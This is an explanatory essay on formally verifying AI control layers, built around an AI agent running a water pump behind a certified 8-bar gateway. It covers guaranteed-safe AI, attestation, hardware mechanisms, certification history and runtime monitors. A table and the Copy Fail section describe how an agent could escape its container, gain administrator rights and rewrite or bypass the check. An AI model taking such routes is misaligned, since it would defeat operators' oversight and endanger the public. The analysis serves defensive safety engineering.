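A more ambitious research programme aims to prove properties of what happens in the world after the layer acts. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argued for building powerful AI systems that provably satisfy human-specified requirements, and called this the only path that guarantees safe, controlled AI of human-level generality. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2023) wanted harm to be impossible according to the laws of physics. Omohundro has also described the aim more modestly, as designing systems so that a specified class of adversaries provably cannot break specified safety criteria. This is close to what a Security Target does when it lists threats and assumptions.

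*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) turned the idea into a general framework with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification according to the world model.

For the pumping station, the world model would describe how pressure throughout the network responds to each setting, given the age of the pipes and the changing demand for water. The specification might require that the chance of a burst in the next hour stays below one in a million and that every hydrant has at least 2 bar of pressure. Such a system could reject a rapid series of pressure changes without a special rule against it, because the world model would predict the damage.

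### Can anyone model the world well enough?

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a reply by one of the framework's co-authors, quotes the main objections of the critic Andrew Dickson. He argues that any guarantee will be about a simplified and uncertain model of the world, and that even a good model needs accurate data about its starting state. His example is the Perseverance lander, which reached Mars in 2021. Engineers verified that its software would not fail because of its own bugs, but they proved nothing about the landing, which a short circuit could still have ruined. Dickson also reads the programme as promising a failure rate of zero, and expects guarantees to cover short periods at best.

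The criticism about zero failures is the easiest to answer. Martinez Suñe points out that the specification can be probabilistic, like the one-in-a-million limit on bursts.

A simplified model can be inexact and still be true. A model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees is correct whether the temperature turns out to be 20 or 49. Researchers call such a model a sound overapproximation. It doesn't require complete data about the starting state, because its prediction doesn't have to be exact.

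Suppose engineers can establish that the true pressure never exceeds the setting by more than 1.5 bar, even with surges and worn sensors. Limiting the setting to 6.5 bar then keeps the pressure at or below 8 bar and reduces the usable range by only 1.5 bar. If they knew so little that they had to allow for an excess of 8 bar, the only safe setting would be zero, and the pump would be useless even though the guarantee was still valid.

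The main disagreement is therefore over whether useful overapproximations exist. One commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* calls the claim that they are feasible "risible". Another asks how anyone would construct a sound overapproximation of human psychology, or specify that an AI must not exploit it. That question is very hard to answer. Engineers can measure how far pressure departs from a setting, and physics limits how far it can go, but nobody has a comparable limit on how an engineer will respond to a persuasive message. The programme looks plausible for pumps and power grids, but much less so for anything that works by influencing people, which is also where control layers fail.

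Even for physical systems, the evidence so far is thin. The reply's example is a table-tennis robot trained in a simulation that represented the bat's soft rubber with three extra springs. The robot could beat most people, so the simulation was good enough for its purpose. But by the reply's own account, nobody certified how far the simulation might be from reality. The robot is therefore evidence that simple models can be useful, but not that they can be sound.

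The framework's supporters also plan for the model to be wrong. A monitor compares the model's predictions with sensor readings, and if the two diverge, a simpler backup controller takes over. This also helps with Dickson's point about short periods, because the proof needed before each command only has to show that the backup could still return the system to safety after the next two steps, not that the agent's whole plan is safe. In the pumping station, the backup might hold the pressure at 5 bar.

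Monitoring is useful even for someone who believes they have a guarantee, because the guarantee depends on the world model being right and the monitor checks for signs that it is wrong. The commenter who wrote "risible" likes monitoring but goes too far in considering it pointless for such a person. Still, the monitor has to detect the error in time, and a pipe can burst within seconds.

Some people who consider advanced AI extremely dangerous are also sceptical. *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book that warns of human extinction, answers "No". It argues that a proof about the real world does not necessarily constrain what an AI actually does, because people may be wrong about how the world works.

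### ARIA's change of plan

The largest test of these ideas was supposed to be Safeguarded AI, a programme of ARIA, the British government's agency for high-risk research. Its original plan, published in early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper".

In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026, Ammann gives two reasons for changing the programme's focus. First, AI had advanced faster than expected, so ARIA moved £18 million from training specialised models to building tools for proof. It expected many of the necessary abilities to arrive soon anyway (ARIA, 2025). Second, a timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme now concentrates on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity, where the thing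 to be verified is usually software.

Neither reason concerns world models, so this is not evidence that they are impossible. But it does mean that the programme's first results will provide more evidence about verified software than about verified control of the physical world. ARIA still hopes to reach physical systems, and Ammann's list of possible applications includes water and wastewater operations. The programme ends in late 2027.

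Ammann expects that as AI takes over the proofs, people will need to check the specifications and assumptions most carefully. The plan also describes a problem that better proofs will not solve. A regulator who receives a proof from someone else needs good reason to believe that it is about the system in question. With two hundred pumping stations, the regulator would need to know that the box in every cabinet is running the program that the proof covers.

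## The operating systems, chips and data centres underneath

The proof about the 8-bar check assumes that the machine running the check behaves as the engineers modelled it. If that machine is a small computer in a locked cabinet, the assumption covers fairly little hardware and software. But suppose the water company rents space in a data centre for its agent and runs the check there too, to avoid buying two hundred gateways. The program and its proof stay the same, but a flaw in any layer of the rented system could now make the check fail.

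| Layer | What it does | How a flaw could defeat the 8-bar check |
|---|---|---|
| Agent framework | Turns the model's text into commands | It sends a command without passing it to the check |
| Container | Keeps a program's files and processes apart from others on the same operating system | The agent gets out of its container and edits the stored limit |
| Operating system | Shares out memory, processor time and files | The agent becomes administrator and replaces the check |
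| Hypervisor | Lets several operating systems share one machine | Another customer's system changes the check's memory |
| Drivers | Operate devices such as disks and network cards | A faulty driver overwrites the stored limit |
| Firmware | Starts the machine and runs inside its devices | It loads an altered operating system |
| Accelerators | Do the model's arithmetic | A chip with direct access to main memory changes 8 to 80 |
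| Network | Carries commands to the pumping station | An attacker inserts a command after the check |

How much of this belongs to the trusted computing base depends on where the check runs. If the check runs on its own machine, and the only route to the pump goes through that machine, the company doesn't need to trust the agent framework or the accelerators any more than it trusts the model. It has to trust the whole server only if the check runs on the same server as the agent, or if the model itself needs protecting, for example from theft of its weights.

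### Copy Fail

The Linux flaw that Moon and Varshney mention as a way around their control layer is called Copy Fail. It let a program with an ordinary user's rights gain administrator control of the whole machine. According to UCLA's *Linux Kernel Local Privilege Escalation Vulnerability (Copy Fail)* (2026), it affected most versions of Linux released since 2017. The University of Toronto's *“Copy Fail” Linux kernel LPE and container escape* (2026) reports that it also let programs break out of their containers. This matters because many companies use containers to confine agents.

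If the 8-bar check had shared such a server with an agent that could run its own code, the agent could have rewritten the limit.

A researcher at the security company Theori found the flaw with the help of AI analysis and reported it on 23 March 2026. Linux's developers committed a fix on 1 April, and the public announcement followed on 29 April. UCLA notes that within a day anyone could download a working attack. Microsoft's *CVE-2026-31431* (2026) told owners of cloud systems to act quickly.

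A hypervisor can provide a second barrier if the operating system fails, and it is usually much smaller than the operating system. But small unverified programs have serious bugs too. *Combining Agentic AI and Lightweight Formal Methods To Find Bugs* (2026) describes an AI agent that wrote specifications for pKVM, the hypervisor that protects virtual machines on Android phones. The agent found four substantial, previously unknown bugs. Some could leak a virtual machine's memory or corrupt the hypervisor's memory.

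### How large the stack is

Linux passed 40 million lines in early 2025, counting comments and blank lines. That is about 4,600 times the size of seL4. The comparison exaggerates the task of verifying Linux, because much of it is drivers and any one server uses only some of them.

At seL4's ratio of 23 lines of proof to each line of C, all of Linux would need 920 million lines of proof, about five times as many as Claude wrote for its 123 libraries. If the length of a proof grows instead with the square of the program's size, Linux would need about 4 trillion lines. Nobody knows which estimate is closer, and the answer probably depends on whether the proof has to show only that Linux doesn't crash or also that it does everything correctly.

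The lines of code in the machine-learning software on top of Linux are harder to count. According to a comment on *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute*, much of this software is closed code from vendors, so an outsider can neither count its lines nor change them. *Numbat* (Tran, 2026) describes typical installations as hundreds of packages that work together only in particular versions. Tran therefore built a complete replacement in one programming language, with no outside packages at run time. Tran tested it against a widely used framework but did not prove it correct. Even testing is difficult, because a faulty training run rarely crashes and usually just produces a slightly worse model.

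Researchers have begun to prove the programs that run on accelerators correct. These programs are also called "kernels", but they do small pieces of arithmetic, such as multiplying two tables of numbers, and are unrelated to an operating system's kernel. TensorLean, a tool built by a team from Columbia University and the security company CertiK, proved 83 of 149 kernel instances correct and exposed 38 bugs, according to Sutter (2026) in *A Team of Researchers from Columbia and CertiK Introduce TensorLean*. The proofs concern PTX, an intermediate language from Nvidia, the largest maker of accelerators. Nvidia's closed software still has to translate PTX into the instructions the chip runs.

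Accelerators are far larger than any processor with a formal proof. Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, has 80 billion transistors, while Hickey's partly verified RISC-V chip has 902 one-bit storage cells. Much of an accelerator consists of the same unit repeated thousands of times, which should make verification easier, but only Nvidia has the H100's complete design.

### Which parts experts would verify first

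In June 2026 the American research organisation RAND published a study in which it asked 23 experts which parts of this infrastructure are worth verifying and which are feasible to verify. According to Society Speaks' *Verified Machine Learning Infrastructure* (2026), the study's purpose was to determine whether formal methods could meaningfully secure the infrastructure AI runs on.

It makes sense to rate importance and tractability separately, but combining the ratings is tricky. *Expert Survey* (2025), in which 53 specialists rated research on AI reliability and security, multiplied the two for a maximum score of 25. By that method, a component rated 5 for importance and 2 for tractability ties with one rated 2 for importance and 5 for tractability. The first might be a hypervisor, where a proof would be very useful but hard to get, and the second a program that hardly anyone attacks.

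Scoring components separately also hides how much they depend on each other. A formally verified hypervisor achieves little if unverified firmware can load a different one. The sample of 23 people is also small. If they rate a component from 1 to 5 with a standard deviation of 1, the average has a 95% margin of error of about 0.4 either way, even if they are a random sample of experts. Small differences in such a ranking are therefore not reliable.

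Judgements of feasibility also go out of date quickly. The RAND study appeared four months before Anthropic and Theorem published their proofs for 123 libraries, and five months before the work on Signal. Judgements of what is worth verifying should last longer, because they depend mainly on what an attacker could do with a flaw.

Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher and co-author of the study, has forecast that compilers, the Linux kernel and major chips could be verified by 2027. How ambitious that is depends on which compilers he means and what would be proved about Linux. CompCert, a C compiler, has been verified for many years, so the compiler forecast is interesting only if it refers to GCC or LLVM, which build most of the software people use. Proving that one configuration of Linux never corrupts its own memory would be a huge achievement, and it looks like an extension of what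 Claude has already done. To prove that Linux does everything correctly, someone would first have to specify everything it does, and its developers release a new version every nine or ten weeks.

A further obstacle with chips is that their makers own the designs, and would have to do the proofs themselves or give someone else access to them. A new design also takes years to reach data centres in large numbers, so a proof finished in 2027 would protect few machines that year.

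Galois' *High Voltage* describes a much smaller attempt, linked to RAND's Center on AI, Security, and Technology. The company set out to verify the part of Linux that opens a WireGuard connection, which is about 1,200 lines, or 0.003% of the kernel. Galois chose code that people use and promised to document exactly where the tools fall short if the attempt fails. A success would support Irving's forecast for small, well-specified parts of Linux, but it would be little evidence about drivers, which often have no published specification.

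An expert's forecast is a reason to prepare for large proofs, for instance by writing the specifications now, but a regulator could not treat it as evidence that a particular server is secure.

### How a chip reports what it is running

Whatever engineers manage to prove, the people at the pumping station still need to know that the distant server is running the proved program. Attestation is a signed report from hardware stating which software it is running. In the example, the pump controller would demand one before it accepts any command:

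1. The chip maker gives each processor a secret signing key and vouches for the matching public key.
2. When the server starts, a small piece of trusted code, called the root of trust, calculates a hash of the next program. A hash is a short number that changes if even one bit of the program changes.
3. The root of trust stores the hash where later software cannot alter it and then starts the program. That program does the same for the next one, up through the operating system to the 8-bar check.
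4. The pump controller sends the server a fresh random number, so that nobody can answer with an old report.
5. The processor signs the random number together with the hashes and a public key that belongs to the check.
6. The controller confirms the signature and compares the hashes with those of the certified version. From then on it accepts only commands signed with the check's own key.

Without the last step, an attacker could pass on a genuine report from the certified server and then send commands from another machine.

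Many computers already have a related feature, secure boot, which starts only software that the manufacturer has signed. Ruiloba Portilla (2025) explains in *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability Standards in the Age of AI* that secure boot needs only a public key that nobody can overwrite, while attestation needs a secret inside the chip, and that anyone who extracts the secret can forge reports. The root of trust is also a weak point. Storing it in read-only memory makes it hard for attackers to change, but also prevents the maker from repairing it.

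Attestation is usually combined with confidential computing, in which the processor encrypts a program's memory and blocks the rest of the server from accessing it. The hypervisor and the data centre's staff should then be unable to read the engineers' PIN.

A matching hash identifies the software but doesn't show whether it has flaws. The server would correctly report the hash of the gateway program with the one-byte overflow, for example. The hashes also describe programs only as they were when they started. An agent that used a flaw like Copy Fail an hour later could take over the running system without changing the hashes in the next report.

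### Physical attacks on attestation

In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University published an attack called TEE.fail. For less than $1,000, they built a device that sits between a server's memory module and its circuit board and records the encrypted data. The processor always encrypted the same value at the same address in the same way, so the researchers could use repetitions in the data to work out secret keys, in some cases including the keys that sign attestations. An attacker with a signing key can make an ordinary computer produce a valid report that it is running the certified check. The researchers also showed that the attack undermines confidential computing on Nvidia's accelerators.

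Intel and AMD, whose processors were the main targets, don't promise protection against people with physical access. That limit is reasonable for a bank worried about hackers on the internet. An AI agent can't open a server either, unless it persuades a technician to do it. But attestation is much less useful to a regulator who suspects the data centre's owner, because the owner has physical access to the servers for as long as they want. The regulator would have to add seals, cameras or inspections.

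Cryptographers are working on evidence that doesn't depend on a secret stored in a chip. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, a system based on zkSNARKs, which are short proofs that a computation was done correctly. Anyone can check them without repeating the computation or seeing its secret inputs. A provider commits to a model, for example by publishing a fingerprint of its weights, and then attaches to each answer a proof that this model produced it. Participants at the *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) thought that proving which version of a model is running was feasible with current methods and commercially useful.

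Such a proof would expose a provider who secretly switched to a cheaper model. It wouldn't show that the model's commands went through the 8-bar check, or that no undeclared second model was running elsewhere. The proof also relies on cryptography, so a mathematical advance could break it without anyone touching the hardware.

### Chips that enforce rules

Some researchers want AI chips to do more than report. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes four kinds of mechanism from an August 2024 workshop. Chips are an attractive place for rules because nobody can copy them like software and few companies make them. In 2023, fewer than one in 400,000 chips produced was a high-end AI chip for data centres.

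The first mechanism would report how a chip has been used, such as how much computation it has done. A US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. A hundred thousand H100 chips, each doing about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, would reach that threshold in 29 days. But the meter in each chip would show only 10^21 operations, the same as if that chip had spent the month serving an unrelated customer. To recognise a large training run, a regulator has to know which chips worked together.

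O'Gara and colleagues propose encrypting the connections between chips, so that each chip exchanges data only with chips it has identified. This could also limit how many chips anyone can link together. Chip makers might want such a limit for their own reasons, since some customers have broken Nvidia's terms by linking large numbers of its gaming chips to train AI.

Checking the location of chips would help enforce export controls. One method is to time a chip's reply to a trusted server. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if a signal takes 10 milliseconds to travel to the chip and back, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. A smuggler can delay the reply, which makes the chip look farther away, but can't make it arrive sooner than the speed of light allows. The method fails if the smuggler extracts the chip's signing key and uses another device near the server to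 reply instead.

The strictest proposal is offline licensing, under which a chip stops working unless it has a valid licence. If the licence allows a fixed number of operations, the chip needs a counter that can only go up and that keeps its count even if someone cuts the power or restores an old copy of the chip's memory. Offline licensing also gives whoever issues the licences the power to switch off other people's computers, and Ruiloba Portilla lists the concentration of power among the objections to chips of this kind.

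All four mechanisms have to withstand owners who want to defeat them, possibly with a government's resources. TEE.fail shows that attacks on current hardware can be cheap. O'Gara and colleagues add that the mechanisms must protect trade secrets and suit many different chips and networks. They also need a long lead time, because makers can't add new circuits to chips they have already sold.

For these reasons, other proposals put the checking equipment outside the chip. Inspectors could tap the network between servers, measure power use, or repeat random parts of a computation on chips they trust. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that existing hardware is enough to verify some international agreements on AI, but that others would need major investment. Repeating a computation is difficult. According to the comment on *A system overview for near term low trust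 AI compute*, an exact match requires every layer to behave identically both times, and any software update can silently change the result.

None of these mechanisms could replace the 8-bar check, because a chip can count operations but cannot detect that using one of its results will burst a pipe.

### Shrink the trusted part or verify more of it

Amazon has reduced the amount of software in its cloud that must be trusted to keep customers' virtual machines apart. oracore.dev's *Nitro’s split kernel turns isolation into math* describes how the company moved this job to a separate program, the Nitro Isolation Engine, and proved properties of it in Isabelle/HOL, the proof assistant used to verify seL4. The rest of the hypervisor still creates virtual machines, allocates their resources and moves them between computers, but it must go through the engine to make changes and can no longer break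 the isolation. On such a server, the water company should put the agent and the 8-bar check in different virtual machines. If they shared one, the agent could still reach the check through a flaw in Linux, and the engine's proof would not rule that out.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) applies the same idea to a whole building, designed to protect a trained model from the most capable foreign governments. The design divides the system into strict partitions, uses data diodes to make connections one-way, leaves out as many features as possible, and reserves formal methods for the most critical components. RAND believes that stakeholders could start building now with proven technology. Because the design limits connectivity, keeps software fixed and restricts physical access, RAND recommends such centres for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. Fixed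 software is well suited to certification, but most AI companies change their software constantly.

Isolation can also limit damage that it doesn't prevent. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) suggests verified network equipment that caps how much data an agent can send out. A model with a trillion parameters, stored in one byte each, takes up a terabyte. At a limit of one gigabyte a day, stealing it would take almost three years, but the cap would not protect a short secret such as a PIN.

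The other approach is to verify more of the layers themselves. *Escaping the Quicksand* (Sewell and Pichon-Pharabod, 2026) calls for action on the processors, operating systems, hypervisors, networks and compilers that everyone relies on. Companies have started to respond. *Full-stack verification is the new trend*, a round-up by Alcides Fonseca, includes Harmonic, whose AI agent fixed bugs in a C library for arithmetic with very large numbers and proved that a faster version was equivalent to the original. Network protocols are a good place to start, because they are short and many products share them. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* reports that formal analysis of a draft of TLS 1.3, which protects most web traffic, helped find an attack that would have let an intruder impersonate a client.

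AI may also make it practical to replace old layers. *AI Security Priorities* proposes tools to prove that an AI's rewrite of a program behaves exactly like the original. Customers want this for a calculation library, but it is risky for an operating system because the rewrite would keep the original's flaws. An exact copy of Linux from 2025, for example, would have included the Copy Fail flaw. Somebody would have to specify which old behaviour to keep.

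A large model needs its accelerators, drivers and libraries, so anyone who wants to protect the model itself can shrink the trusted part only so far and will need much larger proofs. The trusted part of a control layer can be smaller. The water company can remove the other customers, the hypervisor and the accelerators from its trusted computing base by buying two hundred small computers and moving the 8-bar check back into the cabinet.

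## What earlier certification mandates achieved

The regulator responsible for the two hundred pumping stations could order them all to install a certified gateway. Governments have issued such orders since the 1980s, and the results give some idea of what a law on AI control software could achieve.

### "C2 by '92"

Computer makers were expected to start at the Orange Book's class C2, which requires individual logins and a log of each user's actions, and then work their way up. By the late 1980s few products had reached any class, so the US government tried to create demand. In July 1987, NTISSC, the committee that set security policy for federal computers, issued the *National Policy on Controlled Access Protection*, which gave agencies and their contractors five years to bring their systems up to C2. The policy, which officials called "C2 by '92", covered any system that held classified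 or sensitive information and had users with different permissions.

An agency could exempt itself from the policy if one of its own officials stated in writing why compliance would cost too much, be technically unsound or delay operations, and what the agency would do instead. The policy set no time limit on exemptions. It also required C2 protection but did not require an outside body to confirm that it was in place.

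Even so, most agencies ended up with evaluated products. Lipner (2015), in *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book*, explains that most makers had their standard operating systems evaluated at C2, so an agency could hardly buy any other kind. But many evaluated products arrived late. By Lipner's figures, evaluators completed 30 evaluations between 1984 and the end of 1992, and 46 in the following six years, including 17 in 1994 alone. Many of these were for new versions of the same product.

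Makers added the required logins, logs and access controls, and produced a lot of documentation. Evaluators demanded design documents even for C2 products, for which the Orange Book required very few, and some makers hired contractors to write documents that their own programmers didn't use. The evaluated product also wasn't always the one that customers wanted. Lee (1996) pointed out in *Novell's Approach To Red Book Evaluation* that Microsoft's C2 rating for Windows NT covered only computers without a network connection. Lee worked for Novell, a competitor, but Windows 2000's later certificate had a similar weakness.

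The policy did nothing to promote the higher classes, because a C2 requirement gave vendors no reason to offer more. Digital had already cancelled its VAX security kernel by 1990, and Lipner knows of no new project after that aimed at B2 or above.

Lipner concludes that the Orange Book did more harm than good. The C2 features are now common, but he leaves open whether makers would have added them anyway. He isn't a neutral judge, since he was the manager who cancelled the VAX kernel and later ran Microsoft's in-house programme for writing secure software.

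### Evaluated products for national security

The next mandate, from the committee responsible for US national-security systems, applied to purchases. From July 2002, agencies could buy commercial security products for those systems only if the products had passed an approved evaluation, according to CNSS's *National Information Assurance Acquisition Policy* (2003). A contractor quoted in Route Fifty's *Uncle Sam gets tough on rule governing info assurance buys* (2002) said Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld had ruled out waivers, but she thought some would be necessary in practice.

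By 2003 the rule that agencies buy only evaluated products allowed exceptions, called "deferred compliance". The head of an agency, or usually its chief information officer, could approve one unevaluated product for one use, normally for up to a year. The maker had to submit the product for evaluation as a condition of the sale. If the product then failed, the same official could still decide to keep it. Agencies could not defer compliance for encryption products.

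The Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, reported in *Information Assurance* (2006) that the number of evaluated products grew from about 20 in January 2002 to 127 in February 2006, with 142 more under evaluation. Laboratories averaged about two completed evaluations a month over those four years, but by early 2006 five to seven new products were entering evaluation each month. In 2005 NIAP, the certification body, lost about ten of the people who check the laboratories' work, and new staff needed one to two years of training.

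Of the 24 agencies that GAO surveyed, 18 had bought evaluated products. Ten of these found that the evaluated versions were not the latest, and seven could not find an evaluated product of the type they needed. But 15 of the 18 also saw benefits, and the most common was that the evaluations helped them choose what to buy.

The rule's effect on the security of systems is harder to judge. NIAP officials told GAO that nearly every evaluation uncovered flaws and led to two or three fixes on average. A maker could also deal with a flaw by removing the faulty feature from the evaluation. NIAP had not collected figures on any of this, partly because laboratories sign confidentiality agreements with their customers. Larsen, Burton and colleagues (2006), in *Summary of the Review of the National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP)*, found too little evidence to determine whether the benefits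 justified the costs. They still considered the service useful and wanted the government to fund it properly.

The mandate has lasted. Ampex's *CNSSP 11 Committee on National Security System Policy*, a supplier's guide to the successor policy, describes much the same requirement.

### Cryptographic modules

The United States has been much stricter about encryption. In July 1995 its standards agency, NIST, set up a validation programme with Canada, according to NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program (CMVP)*. When a federal agency requires data to be encrypted, it must use a module validated against the FIPS 140 standard. NIST treats data encrypted by an unvalidated module as unencrypted, so an official can't argue that such a module is good enough.

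Many makers have complied. NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program* (2016), which the agency keeps up to date, reports more than 5,000 modules validated since the programme began, more than 1,000 of them still active.

The mandates also led to a long queue. NIST reported a "significant backlog" in its *Cryptographic Module Validation Program* as early as September 2020. On 30 November 2026, its *Modules In Process List* had 181 entries, including a solid-state drive that had been waiting for review since August 2025. NIST may not be to blame for that delay, because a review starts only after the laboratory has paid a fee.

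Certificates also expire while their replacements await approval, and even the strictest American mandate has made exceptions when approvals fell behind. Ivezic's *FIPS 140-2 Sunset* (2026) reports that certificates under the older version of the standard moved to "historical" status on 21 September 2026. Agencies should not buy historical modules, but NIST lets them keep using the ones they have after assessing the risk. In July, FedRAMP, the programme that authorises cloud services for federal agencies, let providers switch to a module that was already approved, keep the expired one, or install the replacement before its approval. Providers who chose either of the last two had to record it as an open vulnerability.

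Delays in certification can also make systems less secure. OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, added algorithms designed to resist quantum computers in April 2025. Hurst (2026) reports in *When can regulated systems move to post-quantum cryptography?* that the validated version followed about 19 months later. By December 2026, only 23 of the 854 validation records Hurst had collected covered the main new algorithms. That month, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that AI had found weaknesses in some of the older cryptography. Organisations now have a reason to switch quickly, but those that must use validated modules may not find a suitable one.

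### Passports and tachographs

The European Union requires certified chips in passports and in digital tachographs, which record how long lorry drivers have been at the wheel. The tachograph is the closer parallel to the gateway, because drivers and their employers may want to tamper with it to hide hours over the legal limit, and they have access to it all day.

The EU's 2016 tachograph rules require an EAL4 evaluation and the vulnerability analysis used at the top levels, the same combination suggested earlier for the gateway. Manufacturers cannot get approval to sell the device without the certificate, so purchasing officers cannot waive the requirement.

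Such a mandate ensures that certified chips exist and that people use them, but it can't ensure that the chips are free of flaws. The Estonian identity cards with the ROCA flaw, for example, contained certified chips.

### Why some mandates took hold

| Mandate | What it covered | Exceptions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| C2 by '92 | Shared computer systems | Agencies could exempt themselves | C2 became normal, mostly after the deadline |
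| US national-security purchases | Most types of security product | Agencies could defer compliance, except for encryption | Many more evaluated products, often in old versions |
| FIPS 140 | Cryptographic modules | Agencies may keep expired modules after assessing the risk | More than 5,000 validated modules and long queues |
| EU tachographs | One type of device | None for individual buyers | Makers need a certificate to sell |

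The US government backed both "C2 by '92" and FIPS 140, so a powerful buyer is not enough to make a mandate succeed. Cryptographic modules and tachographs have a narrow job that a standard can define in detail, and a maker can sell the same design for years, whereas operating systems do thousands of things and change constantly. According to Lipner, the American scheme concluded in 2014 that evaluating whole operating systems added too little security to justify the cost.

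The narrow mandates also gave buyers fewer ways to avoid complying, so four cases are not enough to determine which of these differences mattered most. But an AI gateway resembles the tachograph in every respect in the table. A law requiring certified gateways for pumps would have a reasonable chance of success, provided that the regulator, rather than each water company, decided on exceptions. The regulator would also have to ensure that laboratories and certification bodies had enough trained staff before the deadline, and allow urgent repairs before recertification. A law requiring certification of "AI systems" in general would be much more like "C2 by '92" than the tachograph mandate.

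### Evidence in proportion to the harm

Under the Common Criteria, a developer can often choose the assurance level, but developers of aircraft software have less choice. Their standard, DO-178C, has five levels, and a safety assessment assigns each piece of software to one of them according to the worst harm its failure could cause. The 71 objectives mentioned earlier apply to level A, where a failure could destroy the aircraft. No objectives apply to level E, where a failure has no effect on safety.

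*Design Dimensions for Software Certification* (Ferreira, Kästner and colleagues, 2019) compares the two standards and reports interviews with 18 people who work with them. It gives the passengers' entertainment system as an example of level E. At higher levels, people who did not develop the software must do more of the checks. Evaluators also review the work at four stages of development, which makes it easier to correct a bad design before anyone builds it.

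A regulator could treat AI control software the same way. The 8-bar check would need the most evidence, because people could die if it failed. A screen that shows old log entries might need none, as long as it could not interfere with the check.

The standard's supplement on formal methods, DO-333, lets developers use proofs as part of their evidence. They must justify their assumptions, write specifications in a notation with an exact mathematical meaning, and show that their method of analysis is sound. The supplement on tools, DO-330, sets its strictest requirements for tools that produce part of the aircraft's software, since an error in one could end up in the aircraft. A proof checker produces no such code, and the seL4 project explains that the standard therefore sets no objectives for the checker's own source code. This approach suits proofs written by AI, because a regulator has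 little reason to examine the AI model that wrote a proof if an approved checker has to accept every proof.

Evidence that the standard itself makes software safer is weak. Ferreira and colleagues quote one expert who called belief in the standard "superstition, not science or engineering". Airliners are very safe, but they also have trained pilots, duplicate equipment and careful maintenance, and no comparable fleet flies with uncertified software.

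### Runtime assurance

Engineers can also use a controller they cannot certify, as long as a certified backup can take over. This is called runtime assurance, and the best-known version is the Simplex design. It has a complex controller that nobody has proved safe, a simple backup controller, and a monitor that switches between them. Only the monitor and the backup need certification.

Let *S* be the set of safe states. Let *R* be the recoverable states, meaning those from which the backup can keep the system inside *S* from then on. At regular intervals, the monitor looks at the current state *x* and the complex controller's next command *u*. It calculates Reach(*x*, *u*), the set of all states the system could pass through before the next check. The complex controller stays in charge only if

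Reach(*x*, *u*) ⊆ *R*.

The proof is by induction and assumes that the system starts in *R*. If the monitor accepts the complex controller's command, the system is still in *R* at the next check. If the monitor refuses it, the backup takes over and keeps the system in *S*, by the definition of *R*. The system therefore never leaves *S*, whatever the complex controller does.

Suppose the AI agent controls the pump's motor directly, instead of sending pressure settings. The pressure can rise by at most 0.5 bar a second, and the monitor checks it once a second. After the backup cuts the power, the pressure can rise by another 1 bar while the pump slows down. While the motor is running, the recoverable states are therefore those at 7 bar or less. The monitor has to switch to the backup as soon as it measures more than 6.5 bar, because one more second under the agent could take the pressure above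 7 bar. If the sensor can be wrong by 0.2 bar, the threshold drops to 6.3 bar.

A monitor that intervened only when the pressure reached 8 bar would act too late, because a moving system keeps moving after the monitor intervenes. The engineers therefore need to know how much further it will go. The gateway in the earlier sections could just drop a forbidden command, because the setting then stayed the same.

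### Nuclear regulators and safety cases

In 2024 the nuclear regulators of Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States published joint principles on AI. They advise plant operators to keep AI separate from a plant's safety functions, so that conventional equipment can still work if the AI fails.

*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) applies formal verification to an illustrative scenario in which a robot patrols a nuclear store and measures radiation. A small "safety wrapper" slows the robot above one radiation threshold and, above a higher one, stops it where it is until someone retrieves it. In both modes the wrapper ignores commands from the operator, who might otherwise override it by mistake. The wrapper was modelled formally and verified by model checking, which examines every state that the model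 can reach. These checks apply only to the model.

Stopping is a questionable safe state here, because the robot stops where it has just measured dangerous radiation, and someone may have to go in and fetch it.

Safety engineers record decisions like this in a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular place. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence. For one pumping station, the main claim might be that the agent cannot burst the pipes. The argument would be that every command passes through the gateway, the gateway enforces the limit, and the pipes can withstand 8 bar. The evidence would include the proof, a pressure test and an inspection of the cables.

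The gateway's certificate only assumes there is no second cable, but in a safety case the water company has to show it at each station. A regulator could therefore require one certificate for the gateway and a short safety case for each of the two hundred stations.

Traditional safety cases depend on clear system boundaries, a stable design and known ways of failing. Lee and colleagues argue that modern AI lacks all three. Developers discover some of a model's abilities only after training it, and a supplier can change the model without the owner's consent. A safety case that relied on the agent's good behaviour rather than the gateway would need revision after every such change. Abeywickrama and colleagues have built software that automatically rewrites parts of the argument when a specification or the result of a check changes, which would make frequent revisions less work.

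### How far the comparison with AI goes

Aviation and nuclear power offer a good model for AI that controls a machine with measurable limits and a known safe state. A monitor for such an AI can be small, engineers can calculate when it must act, and the regulator doesn't need to understand the AI.

Many systems have no safe state to fall back on. Turning off a town's water pump protects the pipes but leaves the town without water. A monitor that stops an agent halfway through moving a hospital's records to a new database can leave both copies incomplete. An aircraft can't stop in mid-air, so its backup has to be able to fly it. If people use AI for a job because no simpler program can do it, there may be no backup to certify.

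The monitor also needs a definition of "safe". Engineers can define a safe range for pressure, but nobody can write down the set of safe states for an assistant that negotiates contracts or answers a company's email.

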